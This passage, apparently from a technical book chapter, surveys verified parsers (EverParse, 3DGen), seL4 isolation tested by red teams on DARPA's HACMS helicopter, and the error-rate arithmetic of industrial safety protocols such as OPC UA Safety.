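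The Windows team would accept the validators only if they added no more than 2% to the processor time per byte. The validators met that limit and in some configurations ran slightly faster than the handwritten code, which made extra copies of packets that are unnecessary in a single pass.

Writing the descriptions took much longer than proving the code. *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI* (Ramananandro) estimates that it took about one person-year. Some of the formats were proprietary and had changed over many years, so engineers had to work out from old code and documents what counted as a valid message. They also had to avoid rejecting odd messages that existing customers depended on.

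A separate security team fuzzed the new parsers and found no bugs. Several of the fuzzers then stopped being useful, because the validators rejected almost everything they produced and the tests never reached the code behind the validators. The engineers began using the 3D descriptions to help the fuzzers generate valid messages that would reach the rest of the switch.

That testing matters because Swamy and colleagues make no claim about the switch as a whole. A correctly formatted packet can have a forged sender's address or be a copy of one that an attacker recorded earlier, and a guest can send a correctly formatted command that it has no right to give. The usual format descriptions also don't cover checksums, the numbers used to detect damage in transit, so a damaged packet can pass if its fields still satisfy the stated conditions.

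The switch can also misread a message that the validator correctly accepted. After validation, it reads the code that identifies the message's type and treats the rest as the corresponding C structure. The error occurs if a programmer has matched a type code with the wrong structure.

### When the description is wrong

*3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) points out an easy mistake in describing TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. One TCP field gives the largest segment of data that a computer will accept, as a two-byte number with the more significant byte first. The 3D type for such a number is `UINT16BE`, and an engineer who writes `UINT16` instead gets the opposite byte order. A limit of 1,460, which is 5 × 256 + 180, is then read as 180 × 256 + 5 = 46,085.

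EverParse would prove the resulting parser correct, just as the warehouse robot's governor correctly handled a distance in the wrong unit. Testing which packets the parser accepts would not expose the mistake either, because any two bytes are valid in this field in either order. EverParse's tool for comparing two descriptions searches for an input that one accepts and the other rejects, and it would find none if the descriptions differed only in this field's byte order. According to the manual, two descriptions can accept the same inputs and still give the application different values. To find this error, a tester has to compare the parsed number with the number the sender meant.

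### One encoding for each value

Some applications need a stronger property from a format, that each value has only one encoding. Suppose a payment system keeps a fingerprint, or hash, of every payment order it has processed to avoid processing one twice. If an attacker can write the same order in different bytes, the hash changes and the system pays again.

CBOR, a compact binary format similar in purpose to JSON, allows the same value to be encoded in more than one way. For example, the number 5 can be the single byte 05 or the two bytes 18 05. The standard therefore defines a stricter subset that requires the shortest form. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) gives the first proof that every value in this subset has exactly one encoding.

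Their parsers and serializers satisfy two equations. Let *v* be a value and *b* a string of bytes that contains exactly one encoded value:

- parse(serialize(*v*)) = *v*
- if parse(*b*) = *v*, then serialize(*v*) = *b*

lean-zip's theorem is of the first kind. The second kind could not hold for DEFLATE, because different compressors turn the same data into different files. The fuzzing post describes lean-zip's decompressor as exactly the inverse of its compressor, but the theorem establishes this in one direction only.

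CBOR also allows lists inside lists to any depth. If a parser calls itself once for each level, a deeply nested message can overflow the stack, as a long list of missing entries did in Verdi's leader. Ramananandro and colleagues' verified code uses a fixed amount of stack at any nesting depth. It is available in C and Rust and is competitive with unverified CBOR libraries in speed and memory use.

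The same researchers built a tool for CDDL, the language standards use to describe particular kinds of CBOR message. The tool proves that a definition is unambiguous and then generates a verified parser and serializer for it. They applied it to COSE, a standard for signed messages used in vaccine certificates. They had to adapt the published definitions before the tool could prove them unambiguous. They then combined the generated code with verified cryptography from HACL\* and proved that each object contains the correct signature, under the given key, of the bytes the standard specifies for signing.

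Signatures let a receiver reject messages from anyone without the key, which a parser alone cannot do. They do not stop a key holder from signing something false, or an attacker from resending a signed message unchanged.

### AI agents that write the descriptions

The description is now the part of a verified parser that takes the most work to write, and it is the part that no proof can check. Fakhoury and colleagues tried to automate this work with 3DGen, a system that gives AI agents an internet standard and the 3D manual and has them write a description. A solver then finds packets that the description accepts and packets that it rejects, and Wireshark, an existing network analyser, checks whether each packet is valid. If the description and Wireshark give different results, the agents revise the description and the test is repeated.

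At first, 3DGen produced a description that passed all its tests for only nine of 20 protocols. In most of the other eleven cases, Wireshark was more lenient than the standard. For example, the standard for RTP, a protocol for sound and video, defines version 2, and the agents kept writing descriptions that required a 2 in the version field. Wireshark accepted other numbers, so these descriptions failed the tests. After two of the researchers corrected such tests by hand, 3DGen had at least one passing description for every protocol.

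A description could pass the tests and still be wrong. One description of ARP, which matches internet addresses to devices on a local network, allowed extra data at the end of the message. The standard has no such field, but the tests included no packet that should have been rejected for having extra data. Fakhoury and colleagues also compared the generated descriptions with seven that EverParse's developers had written by hand, and three of the handwritten ones contained errors. In two other cases, the generated description agreed with Wireshark but left out a condition it should have included.

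These experiments used GPT-4, and current models would make fewer of the syntax errors that slowed it down. But even a better model would still need a reliable way to tell which packets are valid. Ramananandro argues more generally in slides that nobody can recover the intended format with certainty from an imperfect program or an incomplete document, so people still have to review the description.

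Microsoft's researchers are now trying to automate the replacement of old parsers too. In AutoParse, which was still in progress at the time of the 2025 slides, AI agents gather scattered parsing code into one function, infer a 3D description from it, and replace the old code with the generated parser. *Proofs Promptly*, by Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, describes agents that translate unverified code into a formal language and infer its specification. When agents infer the description from the old parser, they can copy its bugs into the specification, and EverParse will then prove that the new parser matches that faulty specification.

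## A helicopter that kept flying with compromised software on board

Hyper-V's parsers protect the network switch by checking every message sent to it. Isolation instead lets unverified software run, and protects important code by having a verified operating-system kernel limit what that software can reach. The best-known test of this approach was on a helicopter.

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself, usually with a safety pilot on board. Its flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. Its mission computer communicates with the ground station, manages the camera and sends commands to the flight computer. In 2013 DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a "red team" of professional hackers attack the helicopter as part of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real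 World*, the hackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that this took them less than an hour. The mission software was a single program of 87,000 lines running on Linux, with no internal barriers to stop an intruder.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with hostile software on board. The safety pilot never touched the controls.

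### How the kernel confines a program

The new mission computer ran the seL4 kernel, which controls access through capabilities. A capability refers to one object, such as a thread or a region of memory, and lists what its holder may do with that object. A program without the necessary capability cannot stop another program's thread, read its memory or send it a message. An access-control policy summarizes these rights by listing what each component may do to each of the others.

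The seL4 developers proved two theorems that connect this policy to the running system. Under the first, authority confinement, no component ever gains a right the policy doesn't give it. If *P* is the set of rights in the policy and auth(*s*) is the set of rights components hold in state *s*, then auth(*s*) ⊆ *P* for every state *s* the system can reach.

The second theorem, integrity, states that a component can change only the data that the policy allows it to change. If component A's only right over the rest of the system is to send messages to component B, then A can affect B's message buffer and the state of B's thread, but nothing else outside itself. This holds even if an attacker wrote all of A's code. The theorem also places no condition on what A's messages contain.

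A further theorem establishes confidentiality, meaning that a component can't learn anything about another unless the policy permits it. The theorem covers leaks through the kernel's own memory, but not secrets that a program could infer from how long an operation takes. Abstracts from the seL4 Summit (2026) describe protection against these timing channels as still being verified.

### Four properties and one trusted component

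The researchers first tried the design on a quadcopter with the same two-computer layout. "Formally Verified Software in the Real World" lists four properties that the quadcopter's mission computer had to enforce, even if attackers controlled the camera, its software and all outside communication.

The designers put the camera software and the Wi-Fi link in a Linux virtual machine that they expected attackers to break into. A separate crypto component held the secret keys, checked each message that arrived by radio, and forwarded only genuine commands to the driver for the cable to the flight computer. No other component was connected to that driver. Linux could exchange messages with the crypto component but could not read its memory.

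| Property | What the kernel proofs contribute | What the architecture contributes | What the crypto component must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only authenticated commands reach the flight computer | No component can create a new path | Commands can reach the driver only through the crypto component | Check every command |
| Keys do not leak | Other components cannot read its memory | No component shares memory with it | Never send out a key |
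| No additional messages reach the flight computer | No component can create a new path | Nothing else connects to the driver | Send nothing of its own |
| Untrusted camera software cannot influence the flight | Linux cannot change other components' data | Linux connects only to the crypto component | Never turn data from Linux into a flight command |

Every row depends on the last column, and the argument assumes that the crypto component behaves correctly. Its programmers wrote it in Ivory, a language designed to prevent memory errors. That makes crashes and takeovers less likely, but it doesn't establish that the component accepts the right messages.

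Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the project's final report, describes a public test of the quadcopter. The attackers entered the Linux virtual machine over Wi-Fi. In a version with a deliberate weakness, they found the keys in memory, replaced them with their own and landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". In the secure version, the same memory appeared blank. They then started a program that copies itself until the computer runs out of resources. It crashed Linux and the camera software but nothing else, and the operator restarted Linux by radio within seconds.

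### Connecting code that comes with a proof

An architecture diagram might have half a dozen boxes and a few arrows, but the running system has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. One misplaced capability could open a path that isn't in the diagram. Engineers therefore use a tool called CAmkES, which takes a description of the components and connections and generates a list of all the objects and capabilities. CAmkES also generates the "glue code", a kind of adapter that carries data between components.

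A code generator normally belongs to the trusted base, because a mistake in it could break the isolation. CAmkES keeps its generator out of the trusted base by also generating machine-checked proofs about the output.

The first of these proofs covers the glue code. Suppose one component needs to call a function *g* in another. CAmkES generates a local function *f* that packs the arguments into a message, sends it through the kernel and unpacks the reply. The proof shows that calling *f* is equivalent to calling *g* directly, so a programmer can reason about the two components as if they were one program.

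The second proof groups the objects in the list of capabilities by component and shows that the rights between groups match the connections in the architecture. The kernel's theorems then ensure that the components never gain any other rights. A third proof, which the researchers wrote once for all systems, shows that a precise model of the startup program creates exactly what is on the list. This proof does not cover the program's code.

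The researchers completed the glue-code proof from end to end for only one type of connector. Rockwell Collins adds that the proof assumes valid CAmkES glue code at the other end of the connection. It therefore doesn't cover connections to an untrusted Linux virtual machine, which are the ones attackers are most likely to control, so someone has to add checks on those messages.

Treating a remote call as a local one also lets a hostile component leave the caller waiting forever. For some connections, the HACMS engineers solved this by putting a small monitor with a queue between the two components. The sender adds a message to the queue, the monitor notifies the receiver, and the receiver collects it, so neither has to wait for the other. For each monitor, a tool generates a proof that adding or removing a message either changes the queue correctly or reports failure if the queue is full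 or empty.

On both aircraft, another program called Trusted Build generated the input to CAmkES from a more general model of the architecture. Cofer and colleagues say most of Trusted Build was not verified. The proofs could confirm that the system matched the CAmkES description, but an error in Trusted Build could still have added an unintended connection to that description.

### Two attacks on the helicopter

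Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer in stages. They first ran the old software unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4, which added no security by itself but made the next steps possible. They then separated the flight software from the camera software and the data recorder. They rewrote the flight software in Ivory and added one component to authenticate the ground station and another to check that the station was authorized to give each command. The camera software and recorder were still mostly old code, each in its own Linux virtual machine.

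In the first attack, the red team plugged a tiny computer into the recorder's USB socket. It identified itself as a keyboard and typed in a virus that repeatedly ordered the camera to fold away. The virus spread from the recorder and disabled the camera on the original helicopter, but on the rebuilt one, seL4's memory protection kept it inside the recorder's virtual machine.

Isolation could not stop the second attack. In one navigation mode, the helicopter circles whatever point the camera is aimed at. Boeing altered the camera software, as a compromised supplier might have, to report a point on a mountain just outside the permitted area. The message was well-formed and of a kind the camera software was supposed to send.

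A geo-fence that the engineers had added stopped this attack. It compares the helicopter's position and velocity with a rectangle on the map, and makes the helicopter hover if it is about to leave the rectangle. Hovering gives the helicopter something close to a safe state, which the aeroplane with the frozen airspeed sensor did not have.

The geo-fence limits the harm from a false report but does not check where the camera is pointing. A compromised camera could still control where the helicopter went inside the rectangle. The fence is also two-dimensional, so it sets no minimum height. The fourth property in the table did not hold on the helicopter in this mode, because Boeing had designed the camera to influence the flight.

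DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study of the programme, states that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's partition. This overstates what anyone had proved for the helicopter. Its mission computer used an Intel processor, and Rockwell Collins reports that the proof for 64-bit Intel processors still had gaps between the kernel's design and its C code. The full set of proofs applied to certain 32-bit ARM processors.

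The seL4 Summit abstracts describe a recent extension of the kernel's isolation proofs to 64-bit ARM processors, which covers virtual CPUs for the first time. The kernel provides virtual CPUs to guest systems such as Linux, so in 2017 the integrity theorem also did not yet cover a kernel hosting virtual machines. The flight is good evidence for the architecture and for seL4 as software, but the system it tested did not have a complete proof of isolation.

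### A protected program can still believe a lie

In the same year as the first attack on the helicopter, other researchers showed how much damage false messages can do to an isolated program. Several groups had built systems to run a trusted program on an operating system that might be hostile. These systems kept the operating system from directly manipulating the program's data, but the program still had to request services from the operating system and use the results it returned.

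Checkoway and Shacham (2013), in *Iago Attacks*, showed that a hostile operating system can exploit this by answering a supposedly protected program's requests with a carefully chosen series of whole numbers. These answers can make the program work against its intended purpose, and even carry out any computation the attacker wants. For example, when the program asks for unused memory, the operating system can return the address of memory the program is already using. The program then overwrites its own data when it stores something there.

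On the helicopter the roles were reversed, with a trustworthy kernel and a compromised Linux. But the integrity theorem still allows Linux to send any data over a permitted connection, so the receiver has to treat every value as one an attacker might have chosen. The quadcopter's designers made this easier by allowing the virtual machine to send the other components only boxes that mark where objects appear in the camera's picture. A receiver can check a few coordinates much more thoroughly than every response an operating system might return.

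An error in even a single yes-or-no value can be dangerous. The helicopter's software must determine whether the aircraft is on the ground, because it uses gentler control settings there. Boeing studied errors in this value in a simulator, since testing them near the ground would have put the safety pilot at risk. When the value wrongly indicated that the simulated helicopter had landed while it was still flying, the gentler settings could not keep it stable.

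### What the attackers were not allowed to use

The red team had the source code and design documents, and it took part in design meetings. According to DARPA, the team had six weeks for one round of attacks on the rebuilt helicopter, then started another round with access to the camera's partition. Few commercial products face such a demanding test. Cofer and colleagues report that the assessments found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft.

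The security requirements nevertheless excluded several kinds of attack. The designers assumed the cryptography was sound and nobody could guess the keys. They did not try to prevent an enemy from jamming the radio or flooding it with messages, although the helicopter could follow a fixed plan if it lost contact. They also treated every command from an authorized user as legitimate, including one to crash, because they did not want to limit what a military operator could do. An attacker who stole an authorized user's identity could do anything that user could. The kernel's proofs also did not cover attacks on the hardware.

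The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer sat between it and the outside world. On that reasoning, the flight computer's safety depends on the mission computer checking all communication that reaches it from outside.

Accounts of the programme differ on how much it proved about the whole system. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, says that the researchers proved several system-wide properties, including that the vehicle would act on authenticated messages it received. But "Formally Verified Software in the Real World" says that the link between the high-level security analysis and the proofs about the code remained informal, and that the tools did not yet provide an overall proof of security. Both can be right if the system-wide results are about a model of the architecture.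 The engineers did analyse such a model, using assume-guarantee contracts, but no single theorem connected that analysis to the code.

### Filters, monitors and a new generation of drones

The same team later led work in DARPA's CASE programme, which aimed to build resistance to cyberattack into a system from the start. The seL4 Foundation's *Thank you Collins, Bronze sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2025* credits CASE with a framework for verified initialization, a step that HACMS had proved only for a model.

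The CASE tools also let engineers insert filters and monitors into an architecture. A filter blocks messages that break a stated rule, while a monitor checks for suspicious behaviour over time and raises an alarm. On the helicopter, a filter could have rejected any camera target outside the permitted area. A monitor would need independent evidence, such as the angle of the camera mount, to catch a false target inside that area.

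PROVERS, a later DARPA programme, aims to make these methods usable by engineers who are not proof specialists. DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems* describes a 42-month programme with its own red team. Collins Aerospace leads one of the programme's teams and is applying the methods to RapidEdge, its software for small drones that carry out missions together.

Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports on the first stage of the helicopter's retrofit, in which RapidEdge ran unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. Part of the software ran outside seL4 because the kernel's support for multiple processor cores was not ready. The software that decides where to fly shares a virtual machine with the adapter that sends commands to the autopilot, so an attacker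 who took over that virtual machine could send false commands. Cofer lists firewalls, a network guard and a behaviour monitor among the next steps.

By September 2026, according to the seL4 Summit abstracts, the team's tools could generate some of these monitors from the contracts that engineers already write for verification. The monitors check single components and the whole system while it runs, and can use R2U2, the monitoring tool described earlier.

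Other work presented at the summit deals with device drivers, the adapters between software and hardware. Engineers at Galois, a company that also worked on HACMS, verified an existing Ethernet driver against a model of the device that they derived from its datasheet. Researchers in Sydney point out that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. They are instead extracting verified specifications from the hardware design of an open-source chip.

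Collins is also using language models to write contracts and code. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this on the temperature control of an infant incubator, an example from the FAA's requirements handbook. Given only the requirement files, a coding model worked for more than half an hour without completing one block of contracts. The researchers then supplied rules drawn from a verified example and sent the verifier's error messages back to the model. It then produced more than 40 contracts, as well as application code that passed verification after repairs.

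The team used the incubator as both its first worked example and its test of the method, so the result may not hold for a drone. Tahat and colleagues planned to try the method on another system and to add support for Rust code on seL4.

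## Industrial safety messages sent over networks nobody certifies

Factory engineers can seldom put a trustworthy layer beneath an untrusted network, as the helicopter's engineers did with a kernel beneath untrusted software. A press may receive its stop signals through switches, routers and gateways from several manufacturers, and technicians replace and reconfigure this equipment throughout the plant's life. The usual solution is to certify only the sending and receiving devices and have the receiver check every message.

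Factories used to keep safety signals off shared networks by giving them their own wires and relays. According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016), standards and regulations once prohibited the use of software and networks for this purpose. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional safety*, dates the change to the 1990s, when companies worked together on IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment first published in 1998. PROFIsafe, a protocol for sending safety messages over ordinary industrial networks, followed in 1999.

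IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Engineers choose a level according to the risk, and a higher level permits fewer dangerous failures per hour. Certification differs from formal verification because an assessor examines how the manufacturer designed and tested a device and how often its parts fail, usually without any machine-checked proof. But a certified controller depends on its inputs just as a verified core does, and the same checks could protect either.

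### The black channel

IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (IEC 61784-3, 2021) sets out the "black channel" principle. Engineers treat everything between the two safety devices as a black box and make no claim about its quality. Control Design notes that without this principle, every converter, repeater, hub, switch and router on the path would need its own safety approval.

The receiver's contract assumes almost nothing about the network and guarantees either a correct, recent message or a safe substitute value. The protocol's designers have to calculate the small probability that this guarantee fails.

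The standard lists eight things that can go wrong with a message. The table matches them with the main countermeasures in OPC UA Safety. This newer protocol comes from the OPC Foundation, an industry body that maintains standards for exchanging data between machines.

| Error | What happens | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Bits change on the way | Checksum |
| Repetition | An old message arrives again | Sequence number and timeout |
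| Wrong order | A later message overtakes an earlier one | Sequence number |
| Loss | The message never arrives | Timeout and sequence number |
| Delay | The message arrives too late | Timeout |
| Insertion | An extra message appears in the stream | Sequence number |
| Masquerade | An ordinary message passes for a safety message | Connection identifier and checksum |
| Wrong address | A safety message reaches the wrong device | Connection identifier |

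PROFIsafe uses the same four kinds of countermeasure. It still has a few requirements for the network. For example, there can be no more than 100 switches in a row, and no two devices within one part of the plant can have the same identifier. OPC UA Safety relaxes the second requirement by adding a long random number to the identifier. The chance that two such numbers match is less than 1 in 10²⁸.

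### An emergency stop through a faulty gateway

Suppose a network with a faulty gateway connects a press's emergency-stop button to its controller. The device that reads the button sends one bit, which is 1 while the press may run and 0 once someone has pressed the button. The controller waits at most 100 ms for an answer and runs its checks every 20 ms.

In OPC UA Safety, the receiver requests each message. The controller starts a timer and sends request number 5,001. The button device copies this number into its answer and adds the bit, its identifiers and a checksum calculated from all of these. Only the controller measures time, so the two devices do not need synchronized clocks.

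Someone has just pressed the button, so the correct answer is 0. If the gateway changes it to 1, the checksum no longer matches and the controller discards the message. If it has detected no other such error recently, the controller then sends request 5,002 without restarting the timer, so an intact answer must still arrive within the original 100 ms. When one does, the controller reads the 0 and stops the press. If the second answer is also corrupt, the controller switches to its substitute value, which is 0 by default and also stops the press.

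The gateway might instead repeat the answer to request 5,000, which was 1. The controller ignores it because the number has not changed, keeps waiting until the timer runs out, and then switches to 0. It also switches to 0 if the gateway loses the answer or holds it for too long. If the gateway delivers a still older answer, such as number 4,990, the controller treats the wrong number as an error, just as it would a corrupt message. The same check catches messages in the wrong order and most messages that the gateway inserts from elsewhere.

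A harder case is an answer from the unpressed button on the neighboring press. Its checksum is valid and its number might also be 5,001, but the controller rejects it because its identifiers belong to a different device. An ordinary message, such as a temperature reading, would have neither the right identifiers nor a valid checksum.

The identifiers also include a code calculated from the name and layout of the data. In the OPC Foundation's example, a receiver expecting a vector in inches named "vec3D_in" rejects one in metres named "vec3D_m". This check could have protected the warehouse robot, but only if the new sensor's supplier had changed the name along with the unit.

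If the controller began at the same sequence number after every restart, it might accept an answer that a router had stored before the restart. The OPC Foundation therefore requires the controller to save its last number, start from a random one, or do something equivalent.

### How long a stop can take

The timeout is 100 ms, but the press may take longer than that to receive the order to stop. In the worst case, the button device answers a request just before someone presses the button, and this answer reaches the controller just before the timer runs out. The controller then sends a new request, and the gateway loses the answer. The timer runs out just after the controller has checked it, so the controller notices only in its next cycle. The OPC Foundation's formula for the maximum delay is therefore

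2 × timeout + cycle time = 2 × 100 + 20 = 220 ms.

This quantifies the freshness assumption, as the reaction time *ε* did for the warehouse robot. The machine's designers have to add the time that the sensor, the controller's program and the brakes take. A shorter timeout reduces the delay, but one shorter than the slowest normal round trip will stop the press unnecessarily.

A very short signal can also be lost between two requests. Suppose a hand interrupts a light curtain, a row of beams in front of the press, for 30 ms. If the curtain's device answers one request just before the interruption and the next just after it, neither answer reports the hand. The program at the sending end has to hold the signal long enough for the controller to receive it, and twice the timeout is always sufficient.

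### The arithmetic of undetected errors

No checksum catches every error. OPC UA Safety uses a 32-bit checksum, so a completely scrambled message has about one chance in 2³², or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, of passing. Some patterns of damage are slightly more likely to get through. For version 1.04 of the specification, the OPC Foundation calculated the conditional residual error probability, which is the probability that the checksum misses an error *given* that one has occurred. It never exceeds 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ for any relevant message length and bit error rate. The calculation has to cover each length separately because the probability is several orders of magnitude higher for some lengths that the protocol does not support.

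Turning this into a failure rate requires the number of errors per hour, which nobody can vouch for on an uncertified network. The protocol therefore has the receiver enforce a limit. An engineer sets a minimum interval between errors of 6, 60 or 600 minutes. If two errors occur within that interval, the receiver switches to its substitute value until a person acknowledges the fault. More frequent errors would keep stopping the machine, so the OPC Foundation assumes that any machine in regular use has at most 10, 1 or 0.1 errors per hour, respectively. Multiplying that rate by 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives the connection's contribution to dangerous failures.

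| Minimum interval | Tolerated errors per hour | Undetected errors per hour | Highest level allowed | IEC 61508 limit for the whole safety function, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 600 minutes | 0.1 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ |

In each row, one connection uses 0.4% of the limit. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* explains that the limit applies to the entire safety-related system, so the rest has to cover the sensor, the controller and the motor or valve. In a lecture for Siemens, Walter (2025) gives a stricter limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for communication at SIL 3, which is 1% of the limit for the whole system. A stop signal that travels from a button to a controller and then to a motor drive uses two connections, with a combined rate of 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. A third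 connection would raise the rate to 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ and exceed Walter's limit, but the engineer could choose the 600-minute setting, which would divide the rate by ten.

At 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a single connection would let through about one error every 285,000 years, even if the network always had as many errors as the receiver tolerates. The OPC Foundation's *OPC 10000-15* (2024), the current release, keeps the same hourly rates.

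It does change the figures for safety functions that rarely have to act, which engineers rate by their average probability of failing when needed. Version 1.04 put the connection's share of that probability at 3.504 × 10⁻⁵ for SIL 3 over 20 years. This is the hourly rate times half of the 175,200 hours in 20 years, as if an undetected error remained in place until the end of that period. The OPC Foundation called this estimate conservative and has since replaced it with 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

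The limit on errors also depends on the people who restart the machine. Suppose the network produces an error every minute, and an operator acknowledges each fault at once without looking for the cause. The receiver gets 60 errors an hour instead of one, and the rate of undetected errors rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, 24 times Walter's limit. The OPC Foundation therefore requires the safety manual to warn that frequent faults mean the installation should be checked. "Frequent" means more than once a day at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and more than once a week at SIL 4.

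### Errors that are not random

The checksum calculation assumes that each bit has the same chance of changing, independently of the others. This models electrical noise reasonably well but other faults poorly. With some kinds of encryption, for example, one bit damaged in transit scrambles a whole block when the receiver decrypts the message.

Schiller, Judd and colleagues, in *Enhancement of safety communication model* (2022), respond to this criticism by adding scrambled segments to the model. Their upper bound for the probability that such an error goes undetected is the larger of two numbers: the probability for independent errors that affect between 25% and 50% of the bits, and 1 in 2ʳ for a checksum of *r* bits. The OPC Foundation's calculation already covers error rates up to 50%, and 1 in 2³² is less than 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, so by this bound the published figure would still hold under the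 new model. A 2024 amendment to IEC 61784-3 also introduces a model for faults that damage several neighbouring bits.

Software bugs are harder to fit into either model. If a faulty gateway flips the same bits in every message of a given length, the checksum catches the change every time or never, because detection depends only on which bits change. If the checksum catches it, the press stops almost at once. Otherwise the receiver accepts every damaged message, and the figure in the table does not predict the rate of undetected errors. Very few patterns escape a 32-bit checksum, so a bug that goes undetected is unlikely, but the rate of electrical noise does not determine its probability.

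All of these figures also start at the sending device. If the contact behind the emergency-stop button has stuck, the device will send a correctly numbered and addressed 1 while someone is pressing the button. The protocol can show that an input is well-formed, fresh and from the right device, but evidence that it is faithful has to come from the sensor's design, such as a second contact.

### An attacker in the gateway

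Checksums protect against accidental changes, but the OPC Foundation publishes the formula for this one, so anyone who can alter a message can also calculate a new checksum for it. The identifiers and sequence numbers do not prevent this, because they are in the messages and are not secret. An attacker who controls the gateway could therefore replace a 0 with a 1 and produce a message that passes every check. The probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ does not apply, because the attacker's changes are not random.

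The specification does not cover security. The OPC Foundation calls for a separate threat analysis under the IEC 62443 series of standards and assumes that the underlying communication system is secure enough. IEC 61784-3 likewise contains no security requirements of its own.

The standard remedy is a cryptographic tag that nobody can calculate without a secret key. If only the button device and the controller have the key, the gateway can delay or drop a message but cannot forge one. If the encrypted connection ends at the gateway and a new one begins there, an attacker inside the gateway can still alter the message, even though all the network traffic is encrypted.

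### A gateway that rebuilds the message

A gateway counts as part of the black channel only if it leaves the safety message intact. PROFIsafe does not restrict links between PROFINET and PROFIBUS, two kinds of industrial network, because the same safety message travels across both. The link may wrap the message differently, but the message arrives with its original checksum.

A gateway that translates between two safety protocols, such as PROFIsafe and OPC UA Safety, has to check the incoming message, extract the data, and build a new message with a new number, identifier and checksum. If a memory fault changes the data from 0 (stop) to 1 (run) after the first check, the gateway calculates a valid checksum for the wrong value. The controller then receives a valid command to keep the press running.

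Such a gateway is two endpoints in one box, so it needs certification like any other safety device. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International lists these gateways, which it calls "F-Gateways", among its families of safety devices, all of which need certification to IEC 61508. Installing the protocol on an ordinary computer is not enough, because the calculation is valid only if the endpoints do the checks correctly. Both IEC and the OPC Foundation therefore restrict their protocols to safety devices.

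For a rough estimate, suppose an ordinary industrial computer, used as a translating gateway, corrupts a stop signal internally once in 100 years. That is good for ordinary equipment, but it amounts to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The gateway alone would reach 11 times the SIL 3 limit for the whole safety function, and would contribute almost 3,000 times as much risk as a connection with the 60-minute setting.

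Certified endpoints take a lot of work to build, so some companies share the cost. ifak's *OPC UA Safety Stack* describes a jointly funded project to write endpoint software that a certification body would approve in advance, for single-channel designs up to SIL 2 and two-channel designs up to SIL 3. The receiver's rules amount to a table of nine states and their transitions, so this code would also be a good candidate for a machine-checked proof.

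### When silence is dangerous

When a message is lost or late, the receiver switches to a substitute value, which is safe only if the value suits the machine. A value of 0 can stop a press or a saw, but a crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet drops its load if 0 cuts the power. OPC UA Safety lets the machine's program choose a different response, such as keeping the magnet on and lowering the load slowly. But some response has to be safe without further information from the network. If none is, the designers have to keep messages arriving, for example by adding a second network, and safety then depends on the quality of the network.

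### Changing the program instead of the message

In 2017, attackers entered the computer systems of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and used the Triton malware against its safety controllers. These controllers, from Schneider Electric's Triconex range, shut the plant down if a process becomes dangerous. The attackers reached a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers and began to change their code from there, so they did not need to forge any sensor readings.

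Message checks cannot protect against a reprogrammed controller, which could ignore every reading even if all of them arrived intact, on time and from the right sensor. A machine-checked proof of the original program would not help either, because it would not apply to the replacement code. The trusted base of a safety controller therefore includes the workstation that can reprogram it and everyone who can reach that workstation.

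The attack was discovered because some controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut down part of the plant, as they were designed to do after an internal fault. The controllers had a physical key switch that could have blocked reprogramming over the network, but someone had left it in the "program" position.

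## An aircraft that steers by a camera network

Industrial safety protocols do not check whether the sensor's reading is correct, which is hard to justify when the reading comes from a neural network. Boeing developed one such network, TaxiNet, for an experimental system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways. TaxiNet takes a colour picture from a camera on the aircraft and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its angle to the centreline in degrees. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

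TaxiNet is an adapter, but parsing its output can't show whether that output is true, because "3 metres left" is well-formed wherever the aircraft is. EverParse's approach doesn't help either, because nobody knows how to define in logic which pictures show an aircraft 3 metres left of the line. In the four-variable model, the camera and the network are both part of IN, which a proof about the controller doesn't cover.

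### Replacing the network with its error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, dealt with this by leaving the network out of the model. They wanted to find the probability that the aircraft would stray more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. They divided the taxiway into five strips and the heading into straight, left and right. Then they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures with known positions and tabulated how often it gave each answer for each true position (a table called a confusion matrix).

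TaxiNet identified the correct strip for 62% of the pictures and the correct heading for 70%. Most of its mistakes were mild. It confused left with right in only 8 of the 7,024 pictures taken outside the centre strip.

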